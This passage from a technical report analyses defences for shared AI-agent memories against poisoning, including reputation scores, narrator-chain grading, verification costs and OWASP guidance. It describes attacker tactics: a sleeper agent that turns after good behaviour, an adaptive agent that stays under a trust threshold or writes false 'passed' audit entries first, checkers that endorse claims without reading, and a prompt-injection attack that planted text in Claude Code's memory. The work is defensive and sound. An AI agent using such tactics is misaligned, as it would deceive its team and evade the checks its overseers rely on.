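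Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for an agent's service, but the registry does not check it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. On Ethereum, only two ratings had payment proofs, and both came from flagged reviewers. Self-declared proofs gave no protection, and an agent memory would have the same weakness if it gave extra weight to confirmations that merely named the audit report.

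The standard's designers expected applications to select reliable reviewers and calculate their own trust scores rather than use the raw average. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating systems this requires did not yet exist. They recommend using a median or trimmed average, checking payments, and limiting the influence of each funding source. A median alone would have helped little on the two blockchains where flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ratings.

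The study did not establish whether manipulated ratings caused anyone to lose money. It also concerned ratings of agents' services, not entries in a shared memory. But an open memory that let any account rate its contributors would be vulnerable to the same attack at a similar price.

### Reputation in agent memories

Designs for agent teams already use reputation, but their tests provide little evidence about patient attackers. Raja cites a method by Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) that gives each agent in a team a credibility score learned from its past contributions. Raja mentions no test of this method against an attacker that adapts to the scores. Raja also cites Prakash (2026), who found that assigning work by agents' self-reported quality can be worse than assigning it at random when agents can exaggerate.

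#### Blocking agents that lose trust

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory that runs on a user's own computer and tracks how much it trusts each agent. An agent whose trust falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries. Every agent starts with a trust of 1, and each signal about its behaviour changes this by

δ / (1 + 0.01 × n)

where n is the number of earlier signals. δ is +0.01 for a consistent entry, −0.02 for a contradictory one and −0.03 for one that the system flags.

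A long record makes trust harder to lose because the denominator grows. By this formula, a new agent could write 27 flagged entries before the block took effect. An agent with 100 earlier good signals could write 53, assuming trust cannot rise above 1. A single false audit entry would make almost no difference.

Bhardwaj's tests used a different formula, a count like the one at the start of this section, with agents starting at 0.667. One test simulated a sleeper agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory entries for another 100. Its trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 threshold for a block. But the sleeper followed a fixed script. An adaptive attacker that knew the rule would stop before reaching the threshold. It could also try to write first. If agent 1 falsely records "passed" and agent 2 then truthfully writes "failed", agent 2's entry is treated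 as the contradictory one.

#### Grading every step of a claim's journey

A score based only on an entry's latest author misses errors that came from earlier contributors. If agent 5 has a good record and summarises agent 1's false entry, the summary gets a high score. Raja's framework instead grades the whole chain through which a claim passed. It adapts a method from Islamic scholars, who judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad partly by the reliability of every person who had passed them on.

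Each source, program or agent in the chain is a "narrator" with one of four grades: reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. In general, a claim's grade can be no higher than that of its weakest narrator. If agent 1 is graded weak, agent 5's summary is weak too. An independent chain can raise a claim's grade. Claims are also checked separately for contradictions with existing memory.

Each narrator receives a separate grade for each subject. This hinders the patient attacker, because 50 correct addresses would not improve agent 1's grade for safety audits. But the system then needs enough checked entries from every narrator in every subject.

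Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, using four simulated narrators that corrupted 1%, 2%, 15% and 18% of the claims they handled. The system learned suitable grades for the first three and held back every claim that had passed through a narrator it rejected. In the main comparison, it released at most 4.8% of claims. None of the released claims were corrupted, but the content check was inconclusive for most ordinary prose, so most claims had to wait for human review.

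The system never graded the worst narrator, because too few of its claims were in the sample used for grading. The faults in this test were random, and Raja excludes collusion between agents from the framework's scope, so the framework has not been tested against an adaptive adversary. Such an adversary could deliberately avoid a bad grade by writing only a few entries on each subject.

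## What protection costs in three kinds of deployment

Keeping an entry intact takes far fewer resources than finding out whether it is true. An extra copy of a short note takes up about a kilobyte, but an extra checker has to repeat the research behind the note. Which protections are worth using depends on who may write to the memory and whether anyone besides the writer can examine the evidence.

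### The cost of 1,000 claims

Suppose the supplier team records 1,000 claims, and an agent uses 20,000 tokens to establish each one by finding documents, reading them and writing a short entry. The research then uses 20 million tokens. These figures are illustrative, but the ratios below hold for any number of tokens per claim.

The team needs four storage servers to tolerate one corrupted server if agents sign their entries, and five if they don't. Bhardwaj measured about 1.4 kilobytes per entry in a store of 10,000 entries. At that rate, five copies of 1,000 entries take about 7 megabytes. Ordinary software makes and compares the copies, so this work uses no model tokens.

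To tolerate one corrupted checker, three agents have to examine the evidence for each claim, counting its author. If all three do the full research, the cost rises to 60 million tokens. In general, with N claims that take c tokens each, a share s of them fully checked, and up to f corrupted checkers,

total tokens = N × c × (1 + 2f × s)

| Protection | One corrupted component | Two corrupted components |
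|---|---|---|
| Extra copies of unsigned entries | 20 million tokens, 5 copies | 20 million tokens, 9 copies |
| Full check of the riskiest tenth | 24 million tokens | 28 million tokens |
| Full check of every claim | 60 million tokens | 100 million tokens |

A check can use fewer tokens than the original research if the author names the page that supports the claim. If each checker needs 3,000 tokens, checking all 1,000 claims brings the total to 26 million tokens. But this lets the author choose the evidence. Agent 1 could point the other agents to an old certificate that the supplier earned and leave out this year's failed audit.

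A team that checks only the riskiest tenth of claims should not let contributors rate their own, because a corrupted contributor will rate its false claim as harmless. The team should instead judge each claim's risk by the action that depends on it, and check the claim again when a more serious action comes to depend on it. For example, a supplier's bank account number may be low-risk when it is recorded, but it should be checked again before somebody uses it to make a payment.

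The team can also fully check a random 5% of the other 900 claims, which adds 1.8 million tokens. If a contributor has 20 false entries among those claims, the team has a 64% chance of picking at least one, but the chance falls to 5% if there is only one false entry.

The tokens needed to check an important claim cost little. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, two extra checks on a claim cost 20 cents. If 1% of claims are false and the checks catch 90% of those, checking saves money when a false entry would cost more than about $22. A wrong audit result would cost far more than that, while a wrong opening hour would usually cost less.

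### Measured overheads

Published measurements show a similar gap. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a defence against poisoned links between agents' memories. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. The baselines differ, so the table shows only rough sizes.

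| System | Source | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious phrases, or check of an entry's origin | Bhowmik | No extra tokens |
| Model that screens each message before storage | Bhowmik | +1.5% tokens |
| Model that screens each retrieved memory | Bhowmik | +3.0% tokens |
| All four of these defences together | Bhowmik | +4.5% tokens |
| Control of links between agents' memories | *MAPLE-Guard* | −28% and −35% tokens on two benchmarks |
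| Repeated answers from random selections of memories | Sharma | 10 model calls per question instead of 1 |
| Team of agents that work independently | Kim and colleagues | +58% tokens |
| Team with a central coordinator | Kim and colleagues | +285% tokens |

The defences in Bhowmik's study add only 4.5% overhead because they look for signs of manipulation without examining the evidence. Adding two more checkers in the supplier example would add 200%, but it would provide a different kind of protection.

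Even these defences withheld good information. The model that screened retrieved memories dropped only 2.2% of them, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An audit of 50 dropped memories found that the content justified dropping only two, and that 26 of the other 48 contained something relevant to the question. Accuracy did not fall measurably, though the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Bhowmik notes that the model judged each memory without seeing the question or the message the memory came from. A prompt-injection detector did more harm in an earlier test that Bhowmik cites, where its false alarms cut an agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

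Token use fell in the *MAPLE-Guard* test, probably because agents with fewer links read less of each other's text. Guards that relied on language models increased token use in the same comparison. The test covered only eight agents and a handful of tasks.

The overheads in Kim and colleagues' study cover all coordination, not just checking. The study does suggest that checking catches errors. Relative to a single agent, teams amplified mistakes in their working records 4.4 times when a coordinator reviewed the work and 17.2 times when agents worked independently. But once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, this amplification did not significantly predict how well a team performed.

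#### Paying when writing or when reading

Checking a claim on entry uses tokens once, but a defence at reading time uses them whenever somebody asks a question. Suppose that each model call takes 2,000 tokens. Sharma's method, with ten calls instead of one, then adds 18,000 tokens per question. After three questions about the same claim, it has used more tokens than two full checks of that claim. Running the calls in parallel limits the delay to about twice the usual time, but does not reduce token use. The more often agents read an entry, the better it is to check it before storing it.

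Signatures take very little time to verify, under a millionth of a second each in Sharma's system. Changing the secret key is a greater burden. Sharma recommends changing it every 30–90 days to limit the damage from a stolen key, but each change invalidates all earlier entries. A team could sign them again with the new key, though this would also make the false entries valid again.

### Costs that the token count leaves out

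A typical write to Bhardwaj's database took 4.3 milliseconds with one agent writing and 387 milliseconds with ten. In Pan's simulations, writes took tens of seconds when the memory system called a language model, while reads took less than about a second. Group decisions are slower still. Jo measured about 221 seconds per decision among evaluator agents, so 1,000 decisions made one after another would take about 61 hours. Agents could use a claim while they wait for the verdict, but a false claim would then have time to spread.

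Requiring three agents to research every claim reduces specialisation. A team of six then needs 500 rounds of work to cover 1,000 claims, up from 167 when each agent researches different claims. Each checker also needs access to its colleagues' documents and tools, so an attacker gains more by compromising any one agent.

Designers often use a team of agents to divide the work. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same token budget. On financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and market conditions separately, a coordinated team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, independent agents did 70.0% worse than a single agent. They also found that agents in teams duplicated 41–50% of subtasks. A designer might turn some of this accidental repetition into recorded confirmations with little extra work, as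 long as the agents worked from the evidence rather than each other's notes.

If one of three checkers is corrupted and honest agents misjudge 5% of claims, about 98 of 1,000 true claims will be refused because they don't get two confirmations. The team then has to work without those claims or ask a person to check them.

**Human review.** The GovMem system sent 69% of its proposed entries to a person for review. At five minutes each, reviewing 69% of 1,000 claims would take 57.5 hours and cost $3,450 at $60 an hour. The 40 million extra tokens for full checking would cost $200 at the price assumed above. Reviewing 69% of only the riskiest tenth of the claims would take less than six hours. A person may also not be present when an agent writes to memory. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) notes that memory systems usually store entries at a different time from the user's conversation,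 which disrupts the practice of asking the user to approve each step.

### Three deployments

| | One operator, one model | Several organisations | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues identities? | The operator | The group, from a list of members | Nobody, or a registry that accepts almost anyone |
| Can anyone bound f? | Only for separate faults; one planted text may corrupt every agent | Yes, as a number of organisations, if few would collude | Not without a limit on identities |
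| Are failures independent? | Rarely | Partly | No, since one party may run many agents |
| Can others check the facts? | Usually | Only if members share their evidence | Only if the evidence is public |
| What to buy first | Write permissions, version history, lineage and a different kind of check for risky claims | Storage on members' own servers, one vote per member and signed originals | Checks by the reader, and originals signed by known issuers |

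#### One operator's team on one model

The operator starts every agent, so it can give each one its own key and does not need defences against false identities. Its main problem is that the agents may fail together. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured an error correlation of 0.91 between repeated estimates by one model. At that correlation, three checkers are worth about 1.1 independent ones, so having the same model check every claim three times instead of once would triple the checking bill and add very little protection.

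For the riskiest tenth of claims, adding one check of a different kind is a better choice. Ordinary code could look up the result in the auditor's register, or a model from another developer could read the report. One extra full check of 100 claims adds 2 million tokens. If both checks must agree, one corrupted checker can block claims but can't get one accepted on its own. A single operator can settle such disputes itself, so it may not need a third checker.

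More checkers would not be enough, as an attack on the coding agent Claude Code shows. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by OWASP, a nonprofit that issues guidance on software security, a researcher describes the attack, which was carried out by a team at Cisco. A user copied a software project and agreed to install a package it needed. Malicious text from the package then reached the agent's permanent memory and settings, and affected its work in other projects, even after a restart. Any number of identical agents working on the same project could have picked up the same text. Anthropic's fix was to remove user memories from the agent's system prompt, the instructions that the model trusts most. The operator can likewise treat memory as information to consider and never as orders, which uses no extra tokens.

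#### Several organisations with one store

Storage on several servers is most valuable here, because no company has to trust another's machines. Three companies can supply the three checkers that tolerate one corrupted company, but they are too few for signed storage, which needs four servers that fail separately. A second server at one of the companies would not count as separate, so the group needs a fourth member or an outside host.

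When each company has one vote, f depends on the companies' interests as well as their security. Two companies that want to keep a cheap supplier may both overlook its failed audit, so the group should not choose checkers only from companies that profit from the answer.

A checker can also save 20,000 tokens by confirming a claim without reading anything. To discourage this, the group could mix in false test claims and see which checkers endorse them. Sending each of 20 test claims to two checkers uses up to 800,000 tokens. The group must keep the test claims out of the shared memory, and no company should be able to recognise them.

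Many documents will be confidential. If a company is not allowed to show the others its audit report, paying checkers will not help, and the group has to rely on originals signed by the auditor.

#### An open network

Jo designed DecentLLMs for open blockchain networks, but it assumes that most worker agents and most evaluators are honest. An open network cannot guarantee that unless a fee or some other mechanism limits how many agents one party can register.

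Readers should therefore treat entries as leads and check the ones they intend to use. If a company uses 30 of the 1,000 claims, it needs 0.6 million tokens to check them. But every reader has to do this separately. If 100 companies check the same 30 claims, they use 60 million tokens in total. A group whose members trusted the result could run full checking on the whole store with the same number of tokens.

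### Facts that only one agent can observe

Extra checkers don't help when only the agent that wrote a record can see the evidence for it. This may be the case for much of what agents remember. In Pan's story simulations, only 14–28% of new records belonged to more than one character. Story characters are only a rough guide to working agents, though, and other agents could sometimes have observed a fact that only one of them recorded.

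The company can give other agents access to an audit report, but not to a phone call between agent 1 and the inspector. Once the call is over, the other agents have only agent 1's account of what was said. The team then has three options.

**Labelling the entry as unconfirmed** adds a few tokens. The label has to reach the reader along with the text, which Graphiti's marks on invalid policies do not. Agent 5 could also lose the label when it summarises the entry, so software should attach it to everything derived from the entry until somebody confirms the original.

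The memory can accept an unconfirmed entry without letting it justify a payment or a signed contract. The limit can be stricter for some results than for others, so that an unconfirmed "failed" might pause an order but an unconfirmed "passed" could not release one. A corrupted agent could abuse this to delay honest suppliers, so the pause should be short and should trigger a search for better evidence. Ordinary code has to enforce the limit, because an agent may ignore a warning.

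The strongest option is to obtain a signed original. If the auditor signs its report digitally, any agent can verify that neither agent 1 nor the supplier has changed it. The signature has to cover the supplier's name, the date and the audit number, or agent 1 could present an old but genuine report. The reader also has to check that the auditor has not withdrawn the report. For results from a tool, such as a bank balance, the service that runs the tool can sign its reply before the agent sees it. This option uses almost no tokens but requires an issuer willing to sign. It also shifts trust to that issuer, which can sign a mistaken report.

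### How current guidance compares

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 experts, lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida quotes the entry's nine guidelines and applies them to a health-tracking assistant. Several match the less demanding protections above: least-privilege access, separate memory for each user, a recorded source for each entry, and snapshots for rollback. OWASP also advises against automatically storing an agent's own output as trusted memory, which addresses the loop in which a bad decision becomes evidence for the next one.

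Another guideline is to scan all new entries. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that scans every read and write. Such scans belong in the same category as the lightweight defences that Bhowmik measured. They are useful against planted commands, but they cannot verify whether a supplier passed its audit.

OWASP recommends that a high-impact memory meet two factors, such as a provenance score and a human reviewer's tag, before an agent may see it. This works only if the factors are independent. In Velida's sample code, a new message meets both automatically, because it starts with full trust and the code accepts an age of less than 24 hours in place of human review. A false entry would therefore pass both tests for a day without anyone having looked at it.

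OWASP also recommends letting unverified entries expire. This limits how long a false entry can do harm, but it removes true ones as well. Velida suggests 90 days for stored conversations. If the supplier team applied that limit to the 900 claims it had not fully checked and still needed them all, replacing them would take 18 million tokens each time. After two such rounds, it would have used as many tokens as full checking would have taken at the start. The limit should depend on the kind of fact, since a price may be out of date in a week but the result of a past audit does not change. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends purging memory that is no longer needed. That protects private data, but a team that also purges the lineage can no longer trace what agents built on a false entry.

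Microsoft advises developers to establish where a memory came from before storing it, to enforce access rules outside the model, and to recheck memories for relevance, freshness and tampering when an agent retrieves them. The *GateMem* results support enforcing access rules outside the model. Microsoft's own assistant also checks that each explicit request to store a memory fits what the user wanted. An honest agent that has read a doctored report would pass this check, because the user asked it to record the audit result.

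None of the nine OWASP guidelines, as Velida quotes them, specifies how many confirmations a claim needs or whether its sources must be independent. A team could follow all nine and still accept "passed" from three authenticated agents, each with a recorded source, even though all three had read the same doctored report.
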